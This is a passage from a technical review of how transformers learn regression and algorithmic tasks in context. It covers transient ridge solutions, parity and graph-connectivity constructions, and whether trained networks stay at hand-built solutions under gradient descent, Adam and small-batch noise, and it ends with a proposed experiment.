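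The learning rate also matters more than the complexity account suggests. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, with a constant learning rate, some networks did not reach the memorising estimator even though it had a lower loss. Gradually lowering the rate could bring them closer to it, but in one regression experiment this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

Complexity may still explain why one solution is faster to learn. Every prompt helps to train a general rule, but with M training tasks, only one prompt in M helps the model store any particular task. In Raventós and colleagues' standard run of 128 million prompts, each task appears two million times if there are 64 tasks, but only about 3,900 times if there are 2¹⁵. So a solution that must store many separate facts is slow to learn because it is complex. If so, complexity influences which solution training chooses by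 changing how quickly each is learned, and the two accounts conflict less than their advocates suggest.

None of these researchers has repeated the gradient intervention on regression, which would test the speed account directly. If slowing the growth of a regression network's ridge-like computation made it memorise larger task sets from the outset, the speed account would apply to regression too.

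It is less clear why networks stay near ridge regression above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues' Bayesian model always favors the solution with the lower loss eventually. They consider limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as explanations, but reach no firm conclusion. Storage space alone is unlikely to be the cause in their networks, since 362 tasks with 8 variables each amount to only 2,896 numbers. The two layers may still be limited in how well they can compute with those numbers.

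Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the threshold depends only on training time, and that networks above it would eventually turn from ridge regression towards memorising. In regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, their networks kept getting closer to ridge regression, but they approached the memorising estimator faster. A network can approach both at once if its predictions are still slightly erratic, because removing the errors brings it closer to any nearby target. Wurgaft and colleagues present this as refuting Raventós and colleagues, who had expected networks above the threshold to keep approaching ridge regression. The result does show that measuring only the distance to ridge regression can miss a drift towards memorising. But the predicted turn away from ridge regression did not occur within Wurgaft and colleagues' 100,000 steps, and Raventós and colleagues had seen no change in their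 small network's threshold after 2 million steps.

### Why training can abandon a general algorithm

Whether ridge regression is stable depends on the training data. With an unlimited supply of Gaussian tasks, ridge regression has the lowest possible loss, so training has no better predictor to move to. With a finite set of tasks, a better predictor exists.

The two-task example shows how the pull arises. Suppose that a network's estimate is a blend, with a share p from the memorising estimator and 1 − p from ridge regression. With one example at x = 1, its expected squared error on the training tasks is about

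0.45 + 0.05(1 − p)².

At p = 0, where the network computes pure ridge regression, the error has a slope of −0.10. A small step towards memorising therefore lowers the loss, so ridge regression is not a stationary point for a network that can blend the two estimators in this way. The coefficient 0.05 is their average squared difference. It shrinks as the task set grows, which makes the slope shallower, so a network can stay near ridge regression for a long time. A network may also stay there if the weights that would store the memorised tasks are still tiny, for the same reason that training stalls near a saddle point.

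This instability arises because moving away from the solution lowers the training loss, so a smaller outer step size or less noisy gradients would not remove it.

Raventós and colleagues found related evidence by averaging the weights of networks trained on finite task sets with those of a network trained on unlimited tasks. With large sets, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the two networks' weights, as it would if both networks had learned much the same solution. With fewer than 2¹³ tasks, the loss rose sharply along that line. Such a barrier does not prevent a network from moving away from ridge regression during training, because training can follow a curved path around it.

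Drawing new tasks throughout training can preserve the general algorithm, because it removes the advantage of memorising. With a fixed set of tasks, stopping early also works, but when to stop depends on the number of tasks, M. In Raventós and colleagues' small network, the training step at which the network came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47 over most of the range below the threshold, so four times as many tasks allowed only about twice as many steps.

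## Why are some hand-built solutions hard for training to find?

Training can miss a hand-built solution because tiny errors in the weights ruin it, a partly learned version predicts no better than chance, or the training data favour a shortcut. The clearest evidence comes from tasks other than regression. The construction that implements one step of gradient descent has none of these problems, but the closed-form least-squares construction probably has milder forms of them.

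### A transformer that computes parity

The parity task asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer that answers correctly for strings of any length:

1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all n tokens and so computes k/n, where k is the number of 1s.
2. The first layer's MLP compares k/n with a code i/n stored at each position i, and marks the position where i = k.
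3. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another more to even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd.

They then trained transformers from random weights, using the same position codes and the same numbers of layers and heads. None learned parity, and training with many other settings also failed.

Chiang and Cholak varied only the weight in the construction that computes k/n. Its correct value is 1, and the loss oscillates rapidly as the weight moves away from 1. In a string with 50 ones, a weight of 1.02 makes the network mark position 51 instead of 50, which reverses the answer. At 1.04 it marks position 52 and is right again. With 500 ones, an error of 0.2 per cent is enough to reverse the answer. The slope of the loss away from 1 therefore gives almost no indication of where the correct value lies.

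### Why parity solutions become narrow

This fragility could have been a quirk of one construction. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that every transformer that computes parity on long strings must have it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Parity depends on every bit. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of bits whose flip changes the answer, averaged over all strings. It is n for parity, about 0.8√n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.
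2. Attention dilutes single bits. A softmax head averages over n tokens, so flipping one bit usually changes its output by only about 1/n. If the weights have limited size, the output cannot respond strongly to all the bits.
3. Layer normalisation can restore the response, because its division magnifies small differences when a token's entries are nearly equal. The average squared magnification, multiplied by a constant that depends on the size of the weights, must be at least roughly the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). For parity this bound rises from about 5 at length 100 to about 33 at length 10,000. For majority it stays below 1.
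4. Strong magnification is fragile. Small random changes to the weights usually make the entries less equal, so the magnification falls and the sensitivity falls with it.

The resulting theorem concerns transformers that are wide compared with their depth. If such a network computes parity exactly, with outputs of 1 and −1, then even a tiny random change to its weights changes its output on long strings by a mean squared amount of about 1, which is the same squared error as always answering 0. At any fixed length, however, a small enough change does little harm.

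More recent constructions have the same problem. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer cannot compute parity, and builds a four-layer softmax transformer that computes it without layer normalisation. This is consistent with the third step, because the paper's definition only requires the correct answer to score highest, by however small a margin, and the transformer's position codes can grow with the length of the string.

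### Narrow solutions can still be reachable

A narrow solution occupies a small part of weight space, so random starting weights are unlikely to land in it, though training could still reach it. Hahn and Rofin acknowledge that their theorems describe the loss landscape, not the course of training.

In their own experiments, they trained each transformer on strings of one fixed length and let it learn its position codes. Many of these networks learned parity. At length 25, they report averages over 39 successful runs, in which the network became much more fragile just as the loss fell to zero, as the theory predicts. They discarded failed runs, so the experiment gives no success rate.

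They also measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the outputs of trained networks. The effect grew steadily with string length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller and grew little for majority and other less sensitive functions. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) makes the related argument that, in the MLP layers, functions that depend on products of many bits require larger weights and produce higher curvature.

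The problem largely disappears if the network writes out its intermediate results. After each bit, it can record the parity of the string so far, which depends only on the previous record and the new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that networks trained this way stayed robust to small weight changes even on strings of about 300 bits. Writing out the gradient steps in Huang and colleagues' regression experiments may have helped for a similar reason, since each step was much simpler than the whole calculation.

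### Turning width into a bound on data

If a construction occupies a large enough region of weight space, random guessing will eventually find it. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues used this idea in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) to calculate how many training examples a network needs. Their learner redraws all its weights at random until the network fits every example.

Suppose that each weight can take Q values and that a large network contains the construction whenever M of its weights have suitable values. A random draw then contains it with probability at least Q^(−M). The researchers deduce that

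N ≥ (M log Q + 3 log(2/δ)) / ε

examples are enough for an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Many of the large network's weights can take any value, so M grows in proportion to its width, while the total number of weights grows with the square of the width.

For example, with M = 1,000, Q = 16 and both ε and δ at 0.05, about 56,000 examples are enough, but the learner might need around 10^1204 guesses to find weights that fit them. The bound therefore covers how much data is enough to identify a good solution, not how long any practical method would take to find one.

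The result from Rizvi-Martel and colleagues covers single-head transformers that answer yes-or-no questions about strings, such as whether brackets balance, using programs written in C-RASP, a small language for counting and comparing. They do not treat parity, regression or gradient descent, and they report no experiments. They count only one way of placing the construction inside the larger network, so the true region could be much bigger.

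### When half a solution is no better than none

Parity has another difficulty, which would remain even if its solutions were wide. A network that uses only nine of ten bits predicts no better than chance, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) analyses this problem in tensor networks, which combine their inputs by multiplying arrays of numbers. For parity, the paper rules out spurious local minima of minimum norm, so bad minima of this type cannot trap training. Yet gradient descent cannot learn the class of parity functions, each of which uses some subset of the n bits, in a reasonable number of steps. A downhill path leads out of one half-learned state, but a small move of length t along it lowers the loss roughly in proportion to t^(n/2) at best. With 20 bits, a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by about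 10⁻¹⁰.

In the toy calculation used earlier for attention layers, three small factors took about 100 units of training time to grow. Modeling ten-bit parity the same way, with one factor per bit, would take about 10¹⁵ units.

Majority is different because a rough count of the bits already gives a useful guess. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless claims that gradient methods fail on it. The task is to compute the majority vote among a hidden subset of d bits. Each bit is 1 or −1, and the subset contains a fixed share of the d bits. The paper replaces the true gradient with its average over all possible subsets whenever the two differ by more than a small threshold. According to the theorem, after a polynomial number of such gradients, any differentiable model still has a squared error close to 1, which is no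 better than always answering 0.

The theorem is false as stated. If the hidden subset contains half the bits, then in long strings the majority of *all* the bits agrees with the hidden majority about three quarters of the time. Answering 0.5 when most of the bits are 1 and −0.5 when most are −1 therefore gives an error of about 0.75 without any training. The proof depends on a lemma that, for any input that is not too lopsided, nearly half of all subsets have a majority of 1s and nearly half have a majority of −1s. The lemma fails when a quarter of the bits are −1, because no subset containing half the bits can then have a majority of −1s. Chen and colleagues adapted their method from a proof about parity, where subsets do split almost evenly on typical inputs. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that majority is hard, and Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the majority of all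 the bits without needing fragile solutions.

### Compiled and trained graph networks

Neural compilation translates a program directly into network weights. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) used it to compare compiled and trained versions of the same algorithms in graph attention networks. These networks are related to transformers, but each node attends only to its neighbours in a graph.

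One study covered three graph algorithms: breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level; depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before turning back; and the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest paths. On graphs larger than those used in training, the trained networks averaged 95 per cent accuracy for breadth-first search, 87 per cent for Bellman–Ford and 12 per cent for depth-first search.

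Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training finds parallel algorithms more easily than sequential ones. Longer training records did not explain the difference, since accuracy on breadth-first search stayed at 93 per cent when they recorded the search one neighbour at a time. However, they give compiled programs only for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, so the failure on depth-first search may partly reflect what the network can express.

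The results for the two compiled algorithms are better evidence about whether training can find a hand-built solution, because a network with about 500 weights can run either algorithm exactly. The researchers trained networks of this size from 1,024 random seeds. The best accuracy was 99.6 per cent for breadth-first search and 88.8 per cent for Bellman–Ford, even after they changed the architecture to make Bellman–Ford easier to express. Full-sized networks that predicted well still did not follow the compiled algorithm closely, and their attention resembled it only during the first few steps.

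Saldyt and Kambhampati also started training from compiled weights. In the two cases they report, average accuracy fell to about 81 and 82 per cent, though the best runs kept 98 and 100 per cent. The outcome depended heavily on the order of the training data. Plots of the loss showed that it was flatter around the learned solutions than around the compiled ones, so training seems to lead to wider regions in these networks too.

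### Data that favour a shortcut

Sometimes the training examples make a solution hard to find. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. An exact solution multiplies the graph's adjacency matrix, which records its edges, by itself. Each attention layer multiplies three copies of its input, so L layers can follow paths of up to 3ᴸ edges.

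Two layers can therefore handle paths of nine edges. However, standard two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, whose longest paths have nine edges, even though they were nearly perfect on new random graphs.

The trained networks had partly learned a shortcut that predicts two nodes are connected if both have many neighbours. Ye and colleagues explain this with a simplified transformer whose weights split into a part that follows paths and a part that counts neighbours. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the path-following part, only the neighbour count can lower the loss, so training on such pairs strengthens the shortcut. Training on disconnected graphs weakens it, because it wrongly connects their separate parts. The researchers prove that training removes the shortcut under certain conditions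 on the data, assuming non-negative weights that treat all nodes alike.

Removing training graphs whose longest shortest path exceeds the network's reach fixes this problem. Standard two-layer transformers trained on the remaining graphs succeeded on the two chains. Training data can also be too easy. One-layer simplified networks can follow paths of three edges, but those trained only on graphs with paths of up to two edges did not extend the algorithm to three. The architecture and optimiser were the same throughout, so whether training finds an algorithm can depend on the training distribution.

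### Why one gradient step is easy by comparison

Training provably recovers some solutions in full. In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a one-layer softmax transformer, whose attention depends only on position, to match a teacher model. The teacher averages the inputs at certain fixed positions, multiplies the result by a matrix and may apply a simple nonlinearity. Convolutions with average pooling and some graph networks have this form. With Gaussian inputs and the exact average loss, gradient descent recovers all the teacher's parameters, and the excess loss after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

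A simple calculation suggests why this works. If two positions out of ten matter and attention starts out uniform, the average of all ten inputs has a correlation of √(2/10), or about 0.45, with the average of the right two. The value weights can learn from that correlation, and once they have grown, the attention weights receive a gradient towards the right positions, so each set of weights can improve while the other is still imperfect.

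One step of gradient descent in linear attention has the same advantage. The merged layer described earlier predicts vβᵀUx_q, where β is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the prompt. For standard Gaussian data, β points roughly towards the true coefficients. With ten dimensions and ten examples, βᵀx_q has a correlation of 0.69 with the correct answer before any training.

This correlation shapes the gradient from the start of training. When the weights are small, gradient descent on half the squared error moves U in the direction v × I, where I is the identity matrix. The hand-built solution has the same pattern. If v starts negative, U grows towards a negative multiple of the identity, so the product of v and U still has the right sign. Using separate key and query matrices weakens this early signal but doesn't remove it.

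The solution also tolerates imprecision. In the same example, setting the step size 10 per cent too high or too low raises the error by only 0.9 per cent, whereas changing one weight in the parity network by 2 per cent can reverse its answer. One gradient step is also the best the layer can do on these data, so there is no better shortcut for training to find.

### Where the closed form resembles the hard cases

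Nobody has measured these properties for the closed-form least-squares construction, so what follows is inference. The construction resembles parity most clearly in the scale of its weights. With Hagiwara's output weight of −2,500, an error of 0.001 in the entry it multiplies would shift the prediction by 2.5. Versions with less extreme weights are less sensitive to such errors.

The training signal for exact division is also weak. On Hagiwara's prompts, subtracting the means and taking one well-tuned gradient step, without dividing by the prompt's variance, removes about 98 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. A fixed step size is a good shortcut because the variance changes little between prompts, similar to counting neighbours in the connectivity task.

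However, the closed form is much easier to find than parity in one respect, because training can approach it gradually. A network that subtracts the means and takes a fixed gradient step already predicts well, and adjusting the step even roughly to each prompt's variance improves its predictions further. But the gradient towards exact division weakens as the remaining error shrinks.

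## Does a transformer placed at a hand-built solution stay there under further training?

A transformer should stay at a hand-built solution if that solution minimises the training loss and the optimiser's steps are small enough for the curvature there. The layer that takes one gradient step does minimise the loss, and ordinary step sizes can be small enough to keep it in place. The stack of plain gradient steps does not minimise the loss in networks that can also change their inputs. For the closed-form construction, ordinary steps are probably too large unless its weights are made much less extreme. These are predictions from theory, because no published experiment appears to have started ordinary training at or near a regression construction.

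A network can leave a solution in four ways:

- The solution was never a minimum of the training loss, so training moves downhill from it.
- The weights drift along a set of equivalent weights, while the network goes on computing the same function.
- The optimiser's step is too large for the curvature, so each correction overshoots by more than the last.
- Random differences between batches push the weights out of a region where the average gradient would have kept them.

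### Solutions that are not minima

Training can immediately move a transformer away from a valid construction, as the two-layer stack of gradient steps shows. In the earlier example, where the prompt's matrix H has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25, two plain steps of size 1.6 leave 36 per cent of the error. Raising γ from 0 to 0.05, so that the network also starts to change its inputs, reduces the average squared error by about a fifth. The gradient at the construction is therefore not zero, and training moves the network towards GD++ however small the optimiser's steps are. The deeper networks of von Oswald and colleagues also moved towards GD++ during training from random weights.

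Networks in the transient-ridge experiments also leave ridge regression because a better predictor exists for their finite set of tasks. In a single linear layer, however, the weights that implement one gradient step are the global minimum for Gaussian data. Whether the layer stays there depends on the optimiser.

### Why equivalent weights differ in stability

The two-factor network from the first section shows how step size matters. Its output is a·b·x, and its loss is (ab − 1)²/2. Every pair with ab = 1 is a solution. At such a pair, the matrix of second derivatives is

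[ b²  1 ; 1  a² ],

with eigenvalues 0 and a² + b². The zero belongs to the direction that leads to neighbouring equivalent weights. The other eigenvalue is the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at that point.

Suppose that ab differs from 1 by a small error e. One gradient descent step of size s changes the error to about e[1 − s(a² + b²)]. The error shrinks only if s is below 2/(a² + b²):

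| a | b | Sharpness | Largest stable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0002 |

All four networks give the same outputs, but a step of 0.01 is safe for the first three and fifty times too large for the fourth.

Deep linear networks, which multiply any number of weight matrices, behave in the same way. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, proved that their solutions can be arbitrarily sharp, because multiplying one matrix by a large number C and dividing the next by C increases the sharpness. The minimum sharpness, however, grows in proportion to depth. In the two-factor example it is 2, at a = b = 1, so no solution is stable for steps above 1. With ten factors, the largest stable step falls to 0.2.

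An unstable solution doesn't necessarily make training diverge. *Unbiased Gradients, Moving Stability Boundaries* (Balasubramanian, 2026) gives the exact boundary for the two-factor loss. Gradient descent diverges if s(a² + b²) is above 4. If it is between 2 and 4, gradient descent leaves the solution but normally settles at a flatter one. With a step of 0.0003, for example, a network started near (100, 0.01) ends near (26, 0.04), after its loss has passed a million. Marion and Chizat saw something similar in deep linear networks, where training could succeed even when the starting sharpness was far above the limit. Success depended on whether the step was small enough for the flattest solutions.

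### The hand-built layer is flatter than the trained one

In the two-factor network, the flattest solution has equal factors, and gradient flow reaches this solution from small, equal starting weights. For linear attention, the calculation gives a flattest solution that differs from the one gradient flow reaches from such weights.

If the layer from the worked example has ten dimensions and ten examples and divides its sums by the number of examples, its solutions have a key–query block u × I and a value weight v, with uv = 0.476. The hand-built version has u = 1 and v = 0.476. By the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues, gradient flow reaches u = 0.388 and v = 1.23. When the loss is half the squared error and each matrix product is trained as a single matrix, the sharpness is about 33 at the hand-built weights and about 218 at the gradient-flow weights. Plain gradient descent is therefore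 stable for steps below about 0.06 at the hand-built weights and about 0.009 at the gradient-flow weights.

The difference comes from a row of the key–query matrix that is zero in both solutions. Its entries multiply both the prompt's average of y² (about 10 here) and v, so a small error in that row has a large effect on the prediction, and the effect grows with v. No rescaling of the layer brings the sharpness below about 27, so the hand-built version is close to the flattest available. This kind of curvature affects an optimiser with finite steps but not gradient flow.

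### What changes under Adam

Most of the regression experiments used Adam, which has a different stability limit because it rescales each weight's step by its recent gradient size and uses momentum. The relevant quantity is the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix after Adam's rescaling. If the rescaling is held fixed, the limit is

2(1 + β₁) / (s(1 − β₁)),

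where β₁ is the momentum setting. With the usual value of 0.9 this is 38/s. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022), the preconditioned sharpness of image classifiers trained with full batches rose to 38/s and then hovered there. The ordinary sharpness can keep rising, as *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out.

Adam's rescaling changes during training, and this changes what stability means. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) describes a feedback loop. The gradients shrink near a solution, so Adam divides by smaller numbers and its effective steps grow until the weights overshoot. The gradients then grow, and the effective steps shrink again. Fong and Yang proved versions of this for quadratic losses and observed the resulting gradient reversals in networks from small classifiers to GPT-2 medium. They also found that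 the curvature along the current gradient stays close to the limit even when the preconditioned sharpness is well above it.

Full-batch Adam with a constant step size therefore tends to hover around a solution instead of settling on it. For the two-factor network, Fong and Yang's formulas give a typical error in ab of about s(a + b)/38, where s is the step size. With s = 0.001, the error is about 0.00005 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and 0.0026 at (100, 0.01). The badly scaled solution is 5,000 times sharper, but Adam's error there is only 50 times larger, and both errors are small.

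This tolerance does not protect the closed-form construction, which has extreme weights. In Hagiwara's version with 50 examples and R = 50, the input weight on y is 1/2500, or 0.0004. Standard implementations of Adam correct for running averages that start at zero, so the first update moves almost every weight by nearly the full step size, however small its gradient. Hagiwara trained with a step size of 0.005. With those settings, the first update to a network placed at the construction would change that input weight by more than ten times its value.

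Plain gradient descent would need a step size of at most about 0.0000002, because the curvature along that one input weight is already about 10 million by a rough calculation. With R = 2, the weights are much less extreme and the limit rises to about 0.0001, but Adam's first update would still change the input weight by half.

*A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared ten optimisers that use momentum without Adam's rescaling on one image-classification task. Once the comparison accounted for how momentum enlarges the average step, the optimisers followed almost the same path at low learning rates, though they became unstable at different levels of sharpness. Momentum of this kind should therefore have little effect on whether a network stays at a hand-built solution when the steps are far below the stability limit.

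### How small batches lower the limit

These limits apply when every step uses the whole training set. Regression experiments usually draw new prompts at every step, so the curvature varies from batch to batch. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) found that batch sharpness settles near 2/s under stochastic gradient descent. They define batch sharpness as the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The sharpness of the full loss settles at a lower value, which decreases further with smaller batches.

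Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, attribute the gap to gradient noise, which makes the weights swing more widely along the sharpest direction. Wide swings there tend to carry the network towards flatter regions. They estimate the gap as sβσ²/(4α), where σ² is the noise variance in the sharpest direction, α is the rate at which training would otherwise raise the sharpness, and β is the strength of the restoring effect. A construction whose full-batch sharpness is just below 2/s may therefore be stable with full batches but unstable with small ones.

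Researchers don't yet know the limit on preconditioned sharpness for Adam with small batches. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports a late-training preconditioned sharpness of only 16 to 27 per cent of 38/s for an image classifier trained on batches of 1,000. This result is consistent with a limit set by noise, but doesn't establish that noise sets it.

### Drift without any change in the function

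Gradient flow keeps the difference a² − b² constant, so the two-factor network cannot drift along its solutions. Finite steps remove this protection. If a batch's gradient with respect to the product ab is g, one step of plain gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by exactly

1 − s²g².

The factor is below 1 whether g is positive or negative, so noise that averages to zero still makes the two weights more equal, unless the steps are huge. With s = 0.01 and gradients of typical size 1, the difference halves in about 7,000 steps. A network that started at (2, 0.5) would then be near (1.5, 0.66), with its product still fluctuating around 1. Someone who measured only the distance between the starting and current weights would wrongly conclude that the network had left the solution.

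The one-step regression layer always has such noise, because even the best single gradient step leaves a large error on short prompts, and the best step size varies between prompts. Balasubramanian proved for a two-factor version of the layer that, with a fixed optimiser step, the weights cannot converge to any non-zero point unless all the batches that keep recurring share the same best product of the two factors. Otherwise, the weights can at most fluctuate around the construction. An exact least-squares network trained on least-squares answers would have much less of this noise, since its error is zero on every prompt and every batch gradient is therefore zero.

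### How a batch can push the weights out

Fluctuation can also turn into escape, as Balasubramanian showed for one-layer linear attention trained with plain gradient descent. In the exact version of the analysis, the queries all lie along one line and the prompts' example matrices share an eigenvector. Training can then stay in a plane described by two numbers, and prompt i has the loss

(γᵢab − yᵢ)²/2.

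The coefficient γᵢ depends on the prompt's examples and query, and yᵢ is the target. The losses for prompts with different ratios yᵢ/γᵢ have their minima at different values of the product ab.

After rescaling the weights to A and B, one full-batch step is

A ← A − (AB − μ)B,  B ← B − (AB − μ)A,

where μ grows in proportion to the step size. The solutions have AB = μ, and the balanced one is stable for μ below 1. The update also preserves the inside of the ellipse

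(A + B)²/(2 + μ) + (A − B)²/(2 − μ) = 4.

A network that starts inside the ellipse never leaves it under full-batch training.

A small batch has its own average curvature α and target term ν in place of the population values 1 and μ. Each moderate batch therefore has an ellipse of its own size and shape, and a step that is safe for that ellipse can cross the full-batch one. The batch gradients average to the full gradient, but the coordinate that measures position relative to the full-batch boundary still moves outward on average from a point on that boundary. This happens because the coordinate contains the square of the random disturbance, so inward and outward disturbances don't cancel.

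Balasubramanian tested escape on a population designed for the purpose. Of its prompts, 80 per cent have α = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, and 20 per cent have α = 3 and ν = 2.6. The averages are 1 and 0.6, so μ = 0.6. All runs started exactly at the balanced full-batch solution, where A and B are both 0.775, and full-batch training would have stayed there forever. The results over 4,000 runs were:

| Prompts per batch | Runs that escaped by step 500 |
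|---|---|
| 1 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 4 | 7% |

With single-prompt batches, two prompts of the rarer type in a row at the start of training are enough to make the weights diverge. The first raises both weights from 0.775 to 1.39, and the second takes them to −3.11. After that, either type of prompt increases their magnitude further. Bigger batches make such sequences rare, and essentially all runs with 16 prompts per batch stayed inside the ellipse for the 500 steps. Balasubramanian proved that balanced runs on this population eventually escape at every finite batch size, though this can take an enormous number of steps.

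The percentages are weak evidence about ordinary regression training, because the two prompt types differ sharply and the step size is 60 per cent of the largest that is stable with full batches. With the same prompts and a tenth of that step size, the network never escapes at any batch size by Balasubramanian's own criterion. The solution is then at AB = 0.06, between the two types' minima at 0.02 and 0.087, and neither type can move a balanced network out of that interval. Von Oswald and colleagues also used 2,048 prompts per batch, which makes the noise about 23 times smaller than with four.

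The mechanism may be more general. For independent prompts, the part of the gradient that points out of the two-number plane shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the prompt length. Balasubramanian also derived a boundary-crossing law for softmax attention, in which noise grows as the attention concentrates on fewer examples. In four small softmax transformers trained on text, a single step raised a measure of curvature more, on average, when the batch was smaller. These networks were not doing regression, and the experiment did not test whether they would leave a known solution.

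### How penalties choose among equivalent weights

With a penalty on the weights, solutions that compute the same function no longer all have the same loss. The most common penalty is weight decay, which in its simplest form adds (c/2)(a² + b²) to the two-factor loss. Under gradient flow, a² − b² then decays exponentially at rate 2c, so training no longer stays at (100, 0.01). At the minimum, a = b and their product is 1 − c instead of 1, so the penalty also changes the function slightly.

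Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved the matrix version for pairs such as the key and query matrices. At every stationary point of the penalised loss, the two matrices are balanced, so the penalty on the pair equals c times the sum of the singular values of their product. Such a penalty sets weak singular values to exactly zero.

This could change which regression algorithm is stable. For the earlier inputs with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, very long prompts, and a value weight fixed at 1, the layer keeps a direction under the penalty only if the square of its variance exceeds c. With c = 0.05, it keeps the first two directions, with smaller steps, and drops the others. Training then ends at a shrunken form of principal component regression, which was only a stage on the way to the full solution when there was no penalty.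 A network placed at the full gradient step would lose two of its four directions.

Rotating the key and query matrices together changes neither their product nor their squared size, so weight decay doesn't favour one rotation over another. An l1 penalty can, because it depends on the sum of the entries' absolute values, which rotation can change. If both are 2×2 identity matrices, for example, that sum is 4, and rotating them by 45 degrees raises it to 5.66. The l1 penalty therefore favours sparse weights like those people write by hand, and Hagiwara used it to make trained networks easier to compare with the construction.

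But the penalty also discourages that construction's extreme output weight. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* used a penalty of 0.00001 times the sum of the absolute output weights. An output weight of −2,500 would add 0.025 to the loss, more than 400 times the error of the best trained network. A rough calculation suggests that, among versions of the construction with different values of R, the sum of error and penalty is lowest when the output weight is near −43. Training with this penalty would therefore move a network away from the published weights even if they were otherwise stable.

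### The experiment that would settle it

No existing experiment directly tests whether a transformer stays at a hand-built regression solution under further training, though some come close. Balasubramanian's runs start at an exact solution, but they use a two-number model and a designed population. Saldyt and Kambhampati started training from compiled weights and average accuracy fell, but their networks ran graph algorithms rather than regression. Von Oswald and colleagues averaged trained and constructed weights, which showed that the two are compatible but not that training would keep the constructed ones.

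A direct test would be cheap, since the networks have fewer than 1,000 weights each. A reasonable design is:

| Choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Constructions | One gradient step in one linear layer; two plain steps in two layers; masked closed-form least squares with R = 2 and R = 50 |
| Equivalent versions | Factors rescaled by 1, 3 and 10, with the outputs unchanged |
| Perturbations | None; random changes of 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent to the non-zero weights; in separate runs, small changes to the zeros as well |
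| Optimisers | Gradient descent with very large batches, stochastic gradient descent, and Adam, each with and without penalties |
| Batch sizes | 16, 256 and 2,048 new prompts |
| Step sizes | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.1 times 2/sharpness for gradient descent; 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ for Adam |
| Length | Ten times as long as training from random weights takes |
| Runs | 30 for each setting |

The two-layer stack is a check on the method, because training should move it from its starting solution to GD++ under every optimiser. One set of runs with Adam should collect the running averages for a few thousand steps before changing any weights. Otherwise, the oversized first updates could push the network away from a solution that Adam would have kept.

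In each run, researchers should measure how far the trained network is from the construction in its predictions, mechanism and weights. For predictions, they would take the average squared difference, including on prompts with unusually large or small inputs. For the mechanism, they would compare fitted coefficient vectors in the linear layers. In the least-squares network, they would hold the second normalisation's divisor fixed and check whether the error rises as it does in the construction. For weights, they would measure both the raw distance and the distance to the closest equivalent weights, meaning weights that compute the same function.

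Together with the loss and the sharpness, these measurements would identify how a network left. If only the raw distance grows, the weights have drifted along equivalent solutions. If the loss falls steadily as the predictions change, the construction was not a minimum. Growing oscillations that end at a flatter solution suggest that the step size caused the departure, while departures that disappear with larger batches at the same step size suggest that noise did. For oscillating runs, Andreyev and Beneventano also suggest increasing the step size partway through training. If the oscillation comes only from noise, it should widen and settle again, but if the curvature is already at its limit, the loss should jump sharply.

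If all 30 runs in a setting stayed near the construction, we could say with 95 per cent confidence, as for the earlier ranges, that at least 88 per cent of such runs would stay there.
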